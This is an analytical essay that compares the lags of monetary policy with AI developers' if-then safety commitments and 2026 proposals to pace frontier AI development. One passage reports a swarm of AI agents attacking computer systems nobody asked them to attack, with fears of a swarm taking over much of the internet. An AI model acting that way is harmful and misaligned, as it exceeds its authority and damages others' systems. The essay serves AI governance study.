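# What the Lags in Monetary Policy Suggest for If-Then AI Safety Commitments

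## Three delays that central banks and AI developers share

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), uses monetary policy to keep inflation low and employment high. Officials learn late that the economy has changed, they need time to agree on a response, and the response takes months or years to have its full effect.

If-then commitments come from AI safety, a much younger field than monetary policy. An AI developer promises that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards will be in place. To keep the promise, the developer must discover the capability, decide what to do about it and get the safeguards working, while its models may keep improving. Economists have debated how best to act under such delays since the 1940s. People who write AI commitments can draw ideas and warnings from those debates and from the record of the central banks that tried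 to apply them.

### The policy rate and Friedman's lags

A central bank's main instrument is the short-term interest rate it sets, called its policy rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight, and the Fed's Federal Open Market Committee chooses the target for it. Cochrane (2023) sets out the standard account of what follows a rise. Inflation is slow to change, so a higher policy rate also raises the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). Borrowing then costs more, output and employment fall, and the weaker economy pulls inflation down. Each step lags behind the one before it. A cut has the opposite effects. Cochrane doubts much of this account and thinks that, after forty years of work, it has weak support in both theory and data.

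These delays are usually called "long and variable lags", a phrase from economist Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), where it describes the effects of government deficits. Friedman proposed a system in which taxes and welfare payments would automatically push the budget into deficit in a slump and into surplus in a boom. The government would create money to cover a deficit and retire money when it had a surplus. But if the stimulus from a deficit took too long to reach consumers and producers, it might arrive after the economy had recovered and worsen the business cycle it was meant to smooth.

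Friedman had presented an earlier version to the Econometric Society in September 1947. That fits an anecdote in Cochrane and Nelson's *From Friedman to Taylor* (2026), in which Cochrane asked Edward Nelson, Friedman's biographer, where the phrase came from, and Nelson sent him something from about 1947. Popular accounts give later dates. Marketplace's *Milton Friedman’s “long and variable lag,” explained* (2023) cites Friedman's 1959 testimony to Congress, and the Atlanta Fed (2022) cites a 1971 speech. By then Friedman was applying the idea to monetary policy, and these occasions probably made it famous.

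"Long" and "variable" are separate problems. If a rate rise always took a year to work, officials with a decent forecast could raise the rate a year early. When the lag varies, nobody knows how early to act. In the business cycles that Friedman studied with the economist Anna Schwartz, money growth turned 4 to 29 months before business did, according to Hamburger's *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy* (1971). Friedman concluded that central banks should give up fine-tuning, the attempt to offset every small swing in the economy.

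### One rate rise, from start to finish

Friedman's 1948 article also splits the total lag into three parts. With small changes, they are these:

- The recognition lag is the time between a change in the world and the moment the decision-maker knows of it.
- The decision lag is the time between knowing of the change and deciding what to do.
- The effect lag is the time between the decision and its full effect.

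Economists often group the recognition and decision lags as the "inside lag", because both occur inside the institution, and call the effect lag the "outside lag". The total lag is the sum of all three.

Suppose US inflation starts to climb in March. The government publishes the March price figures in April, but one high reading may be a one-off, such as a jump in fuel prices, so officials wait for the April and May figures. By mid-June they are convinced that inflation is rising, after a recognition lag of about three months. Some members of the rate-setting committee still want one more set of figures, so the committee doesn't raise interest rates until the end of July, after a decision lag of six weeks.

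How long a committee hesitates depends on its members and the circumstances. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls that Alan Greenspan, as chair of the Fed in the 1990s, held off rate rises by repeatedly suggesting that the committee wait one more meeting. In January 2008, with a financial crisis building, the committee cut the rate by three quarters of a percentage point at an unscheduled meeting.

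The effect lag begins after the July vote. Bond prices move within minutes, but rents, wages and supply contracts take longer because they run for fixed terms. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, made this point in Axios' *In monetary policy, it's all about the lags* (2023). A worker whose pay is reviewed each January will keep the same pay until then, when they will bargain in a weaker job market. The employer's prices adjust later still. The full effect on inflation may not arrive until well into the following year, or the year after.

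Meanwhile the monthly figures still look bad. A committee that takes them as proof that the July rise has failed will raise the rate again, and perhaps a third time. Once all the rises have taken effect, the economy slows more than the committee intended. This is overshoot, a response that goes further or lasts longer than necessary because officials added to it before they could see the effects of their earlier actions.

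Some of a policy change's effect can also come before the change itself. Marketplace explains that in Friedman's day the Fed changed policy without a public statement and traders had to work out what had happened, whereas officials now signal their moves in advance. Williamson argues in *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) that credible promises about future policy change behaviour today, before the central bank acts.

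### One dangerous capability, from start to finish

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if the safeguards need more time. In Karnofsky's main example, the safeguards are required only for a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting that help. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them.

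Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by the time of the primer. The names for these policies vary, and "responsible scaling policy" was probably the first, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), which uses "frontier safety policy".

Suppose a developer that has made the weapons promise is training a new model. In March, partway through training, the model becomes able to give a novice this kind of help, but nobody knows because nobody has tried it. The recognition lag starts then, well before release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists.

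The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could produce the weapon. Since no one can responsibly run that experiment, developers use substitutes. Laboratory exercises with a harmless organism are informative but slow and expensive. Biology question sets are quick but much further from the real task. A poor score may also mean only that the testers did not know how to bring out the model's full abilities. The recognition lag ends when the people in charge have a result they believe.

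The decision lag should be short, because the company chose its response well in advance. Friedman saw the same advantage in settling tax changes beforehand, though administrators still need time to implement them. The AI developer must still judge whether the evidence satisfies the "if", which can be hard because a model may score well by drawing on similar questions it memorised in training.

Engineers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, build systems that detect such requests, and tighten security around the weights. A red team attacks these safeguards, and the engineers fix the weaknesses it finds. Friedman's second lag includes everything up to the point of action. For a policy rate, it hardly matters which lag includes implementation, because the new rate applies almost as soon as the committee has voted. Safeguards can take much longer to build than to choose, so here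 the effect lag for AI includes building and installing them.

Here too, some of the effect can come early. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. The company was preparing for a capability its models did not yet have.

| | Central bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
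| Change in the world | Inflation starts to climb | A model gains a dangerous capability during training |
| Recognition lag | Price figures come in until officials trust them | Staff test the model until they trust the result |
| Decision lag | The committee debates and votes | Managers judge whether the result satisfies the "if" |
| Effect lag | Contracts, hiring and prices adjust | Engineers build, test and install safeguards |

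### Where to put the trigger

The length of these lags affects how a developer writes the "if". The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the safeguards must already work. (Karnofsky calls the ability itself a "tripwire capability".) The trigger is the observation that sets off the response, such as a certain test score. If the trigger is at the threshold, the safeguards come too late by the total lag, unless the developer holds the model back in the meantime. The remedy is to set the trigger lower, leaving a distance between trigger and threshold, called the buffer, that covers the total lag and measurement errors.

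Karnofsky's primer describes such a buffer, in which the "then" part starts when tests suggest that the capability is near. Easy tests suit this purpose because a model that answers biology questions badly very probably cannot guide a novice to a weapon, though one that answers them well may not be able to either.

The buffer between the trigger and the threshold must be at least the speed of progress multiplied by the total lag, plus an allowance for measurement error. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on a hypothetical scale and models gain 2 points a month. If recognition takes one month, decision one month and the safeguards four months, models gain 12 points before the safeguards work, so the trigger can be no higher than 48. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and the lags stay the same, the trigger can be no higher than 36. The same calculation applies to any steady rate of progress.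 If progress has sped up, a buffer that was wide enough last year may be too narrow now, even if the company responds just as quickly.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the recognition lag into mathematical form. They rank dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test has detected as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. The tests have a sensitivity, r, which measures how readily they pick up danger at a given level. In the simplest case r is the same at every level. Once a system has moved a distance d beyond some level, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is then

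1 − exp(−r × d).

The chance of detection is zero at the moment of crossing, when d is zero. It reaches one half when d is about 0.7/r and 95 percent when d is about 3/r. Better tests shorten the lag but don't eliminate it. A developer that wants a 95 percent chance of detecting the trigger before a system reaches the threshold needs a buffer of about 3/r for recognition alone, and a larger one to allow for deciding and building. Real tests may do better or worse. The formula leaves out false alarms because it assumes that a system always fails a test for a level of danger it has not reached.

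### Earlier comparisons, and four answers

Writers on AI have described the problem under other names. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures that fall behind quickly changing capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "control lag" for cases where important changes to deployed systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. The paper rightly adds that this lag does not prove that safeguards will fail, since existing restrictions may cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment.

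No published work appears to compare the lags of monetary policy with if-then commitments, and the mapping above is an inference from two separate literatures. The closest comparison with finance is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which starts from the observation that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. Its model is Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, so its parallel is with bank supervision, not monetary policy.

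Economists and central bankers have suggested four main ways to act when every action takes effect late. Each may have a counterpart in AI safety.

- Keep a steady pace. This became Friedman's own answer. In 1958, as Lothian and Tavlas (2016) recount in *How Friedman and Schwartz Became Monetarists*, Friedman first proposed in public that the money supply should grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. An AI developer could likewise strengthen its safeguards on a fixed schedule, without waiting for test results.
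- Set triggers on measured quantities. The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993, derives the policy rate from inflation and the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. If-then commitments in their plain form belong here, with test scores as the measured quantity.
- Act on forecasts. Friedman granted in 1948 that accurate forecasts could make the recognition lag negative, but thought the record of forecasters too poor to rely on. The AI version is to start building safeguards when projections show a model nearing the threshold, before any test has detected the capability.
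- Use judgement and publish the reasons. The Fed treats formulas such as Taylor's as guides only, as Jefferson notes, and its officials explain their decisions in public. An AI company or a regulator could weigh all the evidence about each model in the same way, and publish its reasoning along with the decision.

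## First answer: keep a steady pace and do not react to each reading

Friedman's case for a steady pace applies even to able officials, who can make the economy less stable if their response arrives late. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) reduces the argument to two conditions: a correction must match the disturbance in both size and timing. A policy that fails either condition may do too little or do harm.

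In *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953), Friedman worked out how close the match has to be. The derivation needs only the formula for the variance of a sum.

### When a correction adds to the swings

Let X be the distance of national income from its trend if nobody tried to steady it. Let Y be what policy adds to income or takes from it at the same moment, including the delayed effects of decisions from months before. Income is then X + Y away from its trend. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the size of the swings:

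variance of (X + Y) = variance of X + variance of Y + 2 × covariance of X and Y

The covariance equals r × sX × sY. Here sX and sY are the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), and r is the correlation, which runs from −1, when policy always pushes in exact opposition to the disturbance, to 1, when it always reinforces it. Policy reduces the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means that

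r < −sY / (2 × sX).

Policy reduces variance only if r, the correlation between its effects and the disturbance, is more negative than minus half the ratio of the effects' standard deviation to the disturbance's. Pushing the right way on average is therefore not enough. Suppose the variance without policy is 1 and r is −0.5. If policy's effects are as large as the disturbance, the variance with policy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is no improvement. If they are half as large, it is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. That is the lowest variance possible at this correlation, because the ideal size of the effects, relative to the disturbance, is −r.

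Lags change the correlation. As an illustration (not Friedman's), suppose that income swings in a regular four-year wave and that policy produces an exactly opposite wave that arrives late. The correlation is then −cos(360° × delay / 48 months). The table shows the variance with policy as a multiple of the variance without it.

| Size of policy's effects relative to the disturbance | 3.5 months late (r about −0.9) | 8 months late (r = −0.5) | 12 months late (r = 0) |
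|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Equal | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One and a half times | 0.55 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

Officials could plan for a delay that was always eight months, but if the delay varies and they plan for the average, some effects will come too early and others too late. In this example, an effect that comes eight months early does as much damage as one that comes eight months late. Friedman and Schwartz found leads ranging from 4 to 29 months, so officials who planned for the middle of that range could still be off by a year.

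### From the formula to a fixed rule

The formula implies that a small enough correction helps whenever the correlation is negative, so Friedman needed two further claims to justify a fixed rule, which Bordo and Schwartz report. The first was that neither officials nor economists knew enough about the lags to make such corrections successfully. The second was that political pressure would push even well-meaning officials towards actions that looked good in the short run. Friedman therefore wanted a law requiring the Fed to increase the quantity of money at a steady, known rate. The business cycle would continue, but without the part that erratic money growth had caused, and Congress could improve the rule as economists learned more.

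Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, added that even an accurate, timely reading can mislead. Faster money growth lowers interest rates at first, but it then raises spending, incomes and the demand for loans, which push rates back up within a year or so, quite possibly past where they started. If people come to expect inflation, rates rise further. A central bank may therefore take low interest rates as proof that its policy is loose when they are low because policy has been tight.

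Not all economists who accepted the lags accepted the rule. Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, built a model in which output depends on its own previous level, on present and past policy, and on a random shock. The policymaker responds to the last level of output and to its latest change. The best response was stronger when lags were long but constant. It was weaker when lags were variable, as Friedman would have expected, but constant money growth was never the best policy. If part of each deviation carried over into the next period, a weak response was always better than none, however long or variable the lags were. A strong enough response could make the system unstable.

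This result only partly undercuts Friedman's argument, because the policymaker in the model sees last period's output without error and knows the odds that govern the lags. Friedman thought nobody had that kind of knowledge. Still, the result shows that the choice between a fixed rule and a cautious response depends on how much the decision-maker knows, not just on the length of the delay.

The historical simulations that Bordo and Schwartz collected are mixed too. Friedman found that a fixed rule would have done better than the Fed's policy between the world wars, when the Fed made terrible mistakes. For the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s, most studies found that actual policy did better than money growth of 3 or 4 percent a year. For the late 1960s to the late 1970s, a study of nine industrial countries again found that the rule would have done better. Perhaps a fixed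 rule is mainly insurance against bad central banking, and is worth less when the central bank is competent.

### Why central banks gave up money targets

Many central banks adopted targets for money growth in the 1970s. In October 1979 the Fed, under Paul Volcker, began to control the money supply more directly and let interest rates move as far as they had to. Inflation fell, but the policy also caused a deep recession. The Fed relaxed this approach in 1982, stopped setting a target for M1 (cash and checking accounts) in 1987, and in 1993 downgraded M2, a broader measure that includes savings accounts. Canada dropped its target in 1982, and Britain abandoned its target later in the decade after missing it repeatedly. Germany's Bundesbank kept money targets until the euro was introduced.

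None of this was a clean test of Friedman's rule. Central banks revised their targets and often missed them, and US money growth became more erratic after 1979, as Friedman complained at the time. But central banks gave up the targets mainly because the velocity of money stopped rising steadily, and that counts against the rule as well. Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands, and total spending equals the quantity of money multiplied by velocity. For about three decades the velocity of M1 had risen by roughly 3 percent a year. In the early 1980s, as inflation and interest rates fell and banks began to pay interest on checking accounts, people held more money in those accounts and velocity dropped. If money grows by 4 percent while velocity rises by 3 percent, spending grows by about 7 percent. If velocity instead falls by 3 percent, spending grows by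 only about 1 percent, which is close to a recession. In 2003 Friedman conceded that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success.

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) classes fixed money growth as a rule without feedback, unlike rules such as Taylor's, which adjust policy to counteract changes in the economy. A rule without feedback needs a stable link between what it holds steady and what people care about, because it does not correct for changes in that link.

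### Limits on pace that need no finding of danger

A plain if-then commitment has no effect until a test gives a certain result. The AI counterpart of Friedman's rule would be a limit that applied to every new model, whatever the tests showed. In 2026 several such limits went from theory to proposals, and one was put into practice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable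 swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Under this plan, training would continue more slowly. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. With current models, he thought, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

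Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced in November that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. For federal law, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his reasoning that AI companies already use AI for many harmless parts of their research, while a model that builds its successor with no human involved would be dangerous, and that it is hard to say where between these the danger starts. A fixed waiting period avoids the need to make that judgement.

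The wait still requires someone to judge whether a model advances the frontier, but that is easier than judging whether it could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic also had a reading to go on when it adopted the wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision came weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

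### Did Anthropic delay training or release?

The November essay also announced a delay, which news outlets described differently. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in releases, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) led with a delay in training.

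The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, applies to pretraining, the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph of the essay that states this explicitly. The reports of a paused release are also correct. As Constantin explains, Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improve. Models already on the market stay available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

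Neither the release pause nor the pretraining delay is a steady rule in Friedman's sense. The pause ends when a condition is met. Anthropic delayed pretraining because it judged that alignment and the security of the model's weights were not yet good enough for the next generation. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Only the 14-day wait applies automatically to each frontier model.

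A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot check this, which is a good argument for evaluators inside the company.

### Stricter limits for US developers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, set out four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*:

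- Pause the improvement of frontier models for a time. The government could, for example, make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- Require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, and to publish that research. Only 5 percent would remain for making models more capable. A company that passed off capability work as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.
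- Let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Limit the risk that each company may create, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk.

The first three do not require a finding of danger, although the group would adjust the computing shares as it measured progress. The risk limit is a rule with feedback, and the group considers it the best of the four if assessors can apply it well. The group objects that constant limits on computing power provide most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with safety research.

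Yet the group also sees an advantage in constant limits that Friedman would have recognised. The same limits apply to every company, and violations are easy to see. A risk estimate, by contrast, depends on judgement, so companies will lobby the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a company it dislikes.

The problem with velocity probably has a parallel here, though this is an inference. A limit of 5 percent of computing power holds progress steady only if each unit of computing power keeps yielding the same progress. If researchers find methods twice as efficient, 5 percent yields as much progress as 10 percent did before, and the rule does not adjust for the change.

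Waiting periods work better in this respect. Suppose a company needs 180 days to turn one model into a better one. A 14-day wait before the work starts lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent. If AI speeds up the research and shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it by about 47 percent, so the limit tightens automatically as progress accelerates. These figures assume that all work stops during the wait. In practice people and older models carry on, so the true slowdown is smaller. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to work similarly, with the largest effect if AI progress becomes very fast. The group adds that sceptics of such rapid progress might accept the rule because, if they are right, it will impose little burden.

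### A slower drive towards an unseen edge

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks all this misses the point. In response to Amodei's September essay, he compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, he said, when the only safe thing was to stop. After the November essay, Häggström raised the 50 to 85. If six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and no progress happens during the 14-day waits, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström considers six generations an optimistic guess.

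Friedman also used a car. *Alternative Perspectives on Stabilization Policy*, a textbook chapter, opens with his image of a back-seat passenger who occasionally leans over and jerks the steering wheel. If everybody leaves the wheel alone, Friedman's car stays more or less on the road, because an economy in a slump tends to recover, while Häggström's goes over the edge. AI capabilities don't swing around a normal level, so a steady pace has no safe average to return to, and Friedman's variance formula doesn't support it. His advice not to rely on knowledge one lacks still applies, but in thick fog it is a reason to brake.

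How much slowing down helps depends on the lags, because the buffer a developer needs grows with the speed of progress multiplied by the total lag. A driver who slows from 90 to 85 needs about 6 percent less buffer, and one who slows to 50 needs 44 percent less. But neither reduction helps a driver who can't tell where the edge is, unless the driver uses the extra time to see further. Amodei promises to use the time that way, and Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to work on safety and security.

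The reply to Häggström is that nobody can stop AI development, or that stopping would be worse than continuing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

"Infeasible" seems too strong for a pause within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with little preparation, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. A worldwide pause may well be infeasible, at least for now.

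Whether stopping alone is "undesirable" depends on how much safer the careful developer is than its rivals. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post gave illustrative numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology and 60 percent when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad choice. But Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If the true figures were 62 and 60 percent, the case for staying in the race would nearly disappear, and even a small chance that others would follow a company that stopped could outweigh it. Häggström rejects this kind of calculation altogether and holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. His narrower criticism of the 14-day wait is hard to answer, because the wait offers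 very little protection. Amodei calls it a small first step and an experiment.

### What a fixed wait does to the recognition lag

A waiting period postpones one risky use of the model, so that more of the recognition lag can pass before that use begins. It does not help anyone discover a dangerous capability sooner. In the earlier invented example, a developer took one month to recognise a capability, one to decide what to do and four to build the safeguards. A wait of 14 days would cover about half of the first month. Sixty to 90 days would cover recognition and decision, and at most one month of building. Nine months would cover all three stages, with three months to spare.

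Even a long wait can start too late, because the dangerous ability may appear partway through training and the wait begins only when training ends. Anthropic's wait also covers only research to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff may use the new model for other work from the first day.

Waiting is also useless if the testers only repeat the same tests. In the formula of Bova and colleagues, the chance of detection depends on how far a system has moved past a given level and on how sensitive the tests are. A finished model moves no further, so if the tests had a 50 percent chance of detecting the danger on the first day, the formula still gives 50 percent on the fourteenth. If the testers use the two weeks to double the sensitivity of their tests, the chance rises to 75 percent.

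The wait then ends on a date that does not depend on what the testers have found. A bad result will keep the model out of use only if the developer has decided beforehand which results would extend the wait.

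## Second answer: announce triggers and act when they are reached

A decision-maker can choose a quantity to watch, announce in advance what it will do when that quantity reaches a certain level, and then do it.

The main benefit of announcing triggers is a shorter decision lag. Officials who have already agreed on a response have less room to wait one more meeting, as Greenspan persuaded the Fed's committee to do in the 1990s. An announced rule also lets other people plan. If bond traders know how the central bank responds to high inflation, long-term interest rates rise as soon as the price figures come out, so part of the effect arrives before the committee meets. A trigger also imposes little burden until the danger is near, whereas a steady limit on pace is a burden from the first day.

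The recognition lag remains. A rule can respond only to a reading, and the reading may be late or wrong.

### The Taylor rule

The best-known rule of this kind in monetary policy is Taylor's:

policy rate = inflation + neutral real rate + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral real rate is the real interest rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. Taylor put it at 2 percent and the inflation target at 2 percent as well. Suppose inflation is 4 percent and the economy is producing 1 percent more than it can sustain, so that the output gap is +1. The rule gives

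4 + 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 percent.

If inflation then rises to 5 percent, the rule gives a policy rate of 9 percent. That rate rises by 1.5 points for each point of inflation because inflation enters the formula twice. The real rate therefore rises from 3.5 to 4 percent, and borrowing becomes more expensive. A central bank that raised its rate by only half a point would let the real rate fall and add to the inflation it was trying to stop.

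Taylor's rule came close to the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, although the Fed was not following it. Cochrane (2025) points out in *The Next Strategy Reviews* that Taylor never wanted central banks to apply the rule mechanically. Officials should start from the rule and explain why they depart from it. Cochrane adds that the rule works fairly well in many models of the economy, which is useful when nobody knows which model is right. One of the rule's inputs, the output gap, is an estimate that economists often revise heavily.

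The rule scales its response to inflation, so if officials misread inflation by 0.2 points, they set the policy rate wrong by only 0.3 points. An if-then commitment usually applies either all of its extra safeguards or none, depending on whether a model scores above the trigger. A small measurement error near the trigger can therefore change the whole response.

### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

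When Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer in 2024, the best models probably could not help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction, and people disagreed about when later models might. An if-then commitment lets them agree on a policy anyway. People who think the capability is close can expect strong safeguards soon, while people who think it is decades away or will never come can expect the commitment to require little more than regular tests.

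The primer's example is more precise than most company policies. The person the model helps probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model has the dangerous capability if it gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A developer that cannot put the required safeguards in place must not offer the model to users or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause further development when warning signs appeared.

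Karnofsky also expected that testers would know what their tests were for, and that managers could use the date they expected the capability to work out when they had to start hiring. If developers could not sell powerful models without strong safeguards, they would compete to build good safeguards. Companies would also find out which commitments were practical before governments wrote them into law. But he thought voluntary promises alone would not stop companies from racing towards large profits. He allowed for an escape clause that would release a company if a rival without such a commitment was about to overtake it. He also thought the method was poorly suited to harms that build up from many small incidents.

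Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed that developers set triggers only for dangers that could do enormous damage, such as those with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, and only where the safeguards are hard to build. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, the developer should install it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Triggers are therefore meant for cases in which the effect lag is long, which are also the cases that need the widest buffer.

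The *Sketch* also criticises the thresholds that companies had published by then. Phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" are vague, and a company that must argue about their meaning after a worrying test loses much of the time it hoped to save by deciding early. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could then show this, so the developer should assume that it can help.

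### Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's two thresholds

Anthropic built versions 1.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023 to May 2025) around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More dangerous capabilities required a higher level with stricter safeguards. At ASL-3, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and a state should be able to do so only at significant expense. Anthropic also needed strong measures against misuse, including a maximum response time when someone found a way around them. It promised to pause deployment and development if the safeguards were not ready.

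Version 1.0 included an explicit buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from later training and better tools. It designed the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. The fourfold rule made tests more frequent when training sped up. But staff still needed weeks or months to run the tests and build the safeguards, and faster training would use up the remaining factor of 1.5 sooner.

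Version 2.0 (October 2024) separated capability thresholds from safeguard standards, so that different dangers could require different combinations of security and protection against misuse. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept this structure, but version 3 (2026) loosened the link between threshold and response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI then needs suitable security while it develops the model and effective safeguards before it deploys it. The Critical threshold is for dangers without precedent, such as designing a highly dangerous new pathogen. At this threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt further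 development until it has specified them.

For self-improvement, the High threshold is partly an early trigger for the Critical one. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. At High, OpenAI requires only tighter security. OpenAI says it set this threshold because by then it must have made significant progress on the larger investments that Critical will require.

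OpenAI gives two alternative definitions of critical self-improvement, which it labels a leading indicator and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI's models would make as much progress as in about fifteen months at the 2024 rate before that condition was met. The leading indicator may give earlier warning, but only if testers can recognise a superhuman researcher.

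### OpenAI's proposal for limits that all developers share

A company that stops at its own threshold may fall behind one that does not. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. Developers usually work with the logarithm of this number, the pretraining loss. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8.

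Developers would promise not to go beyond a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. They could then move on to the next limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify the level of the limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for a breach.

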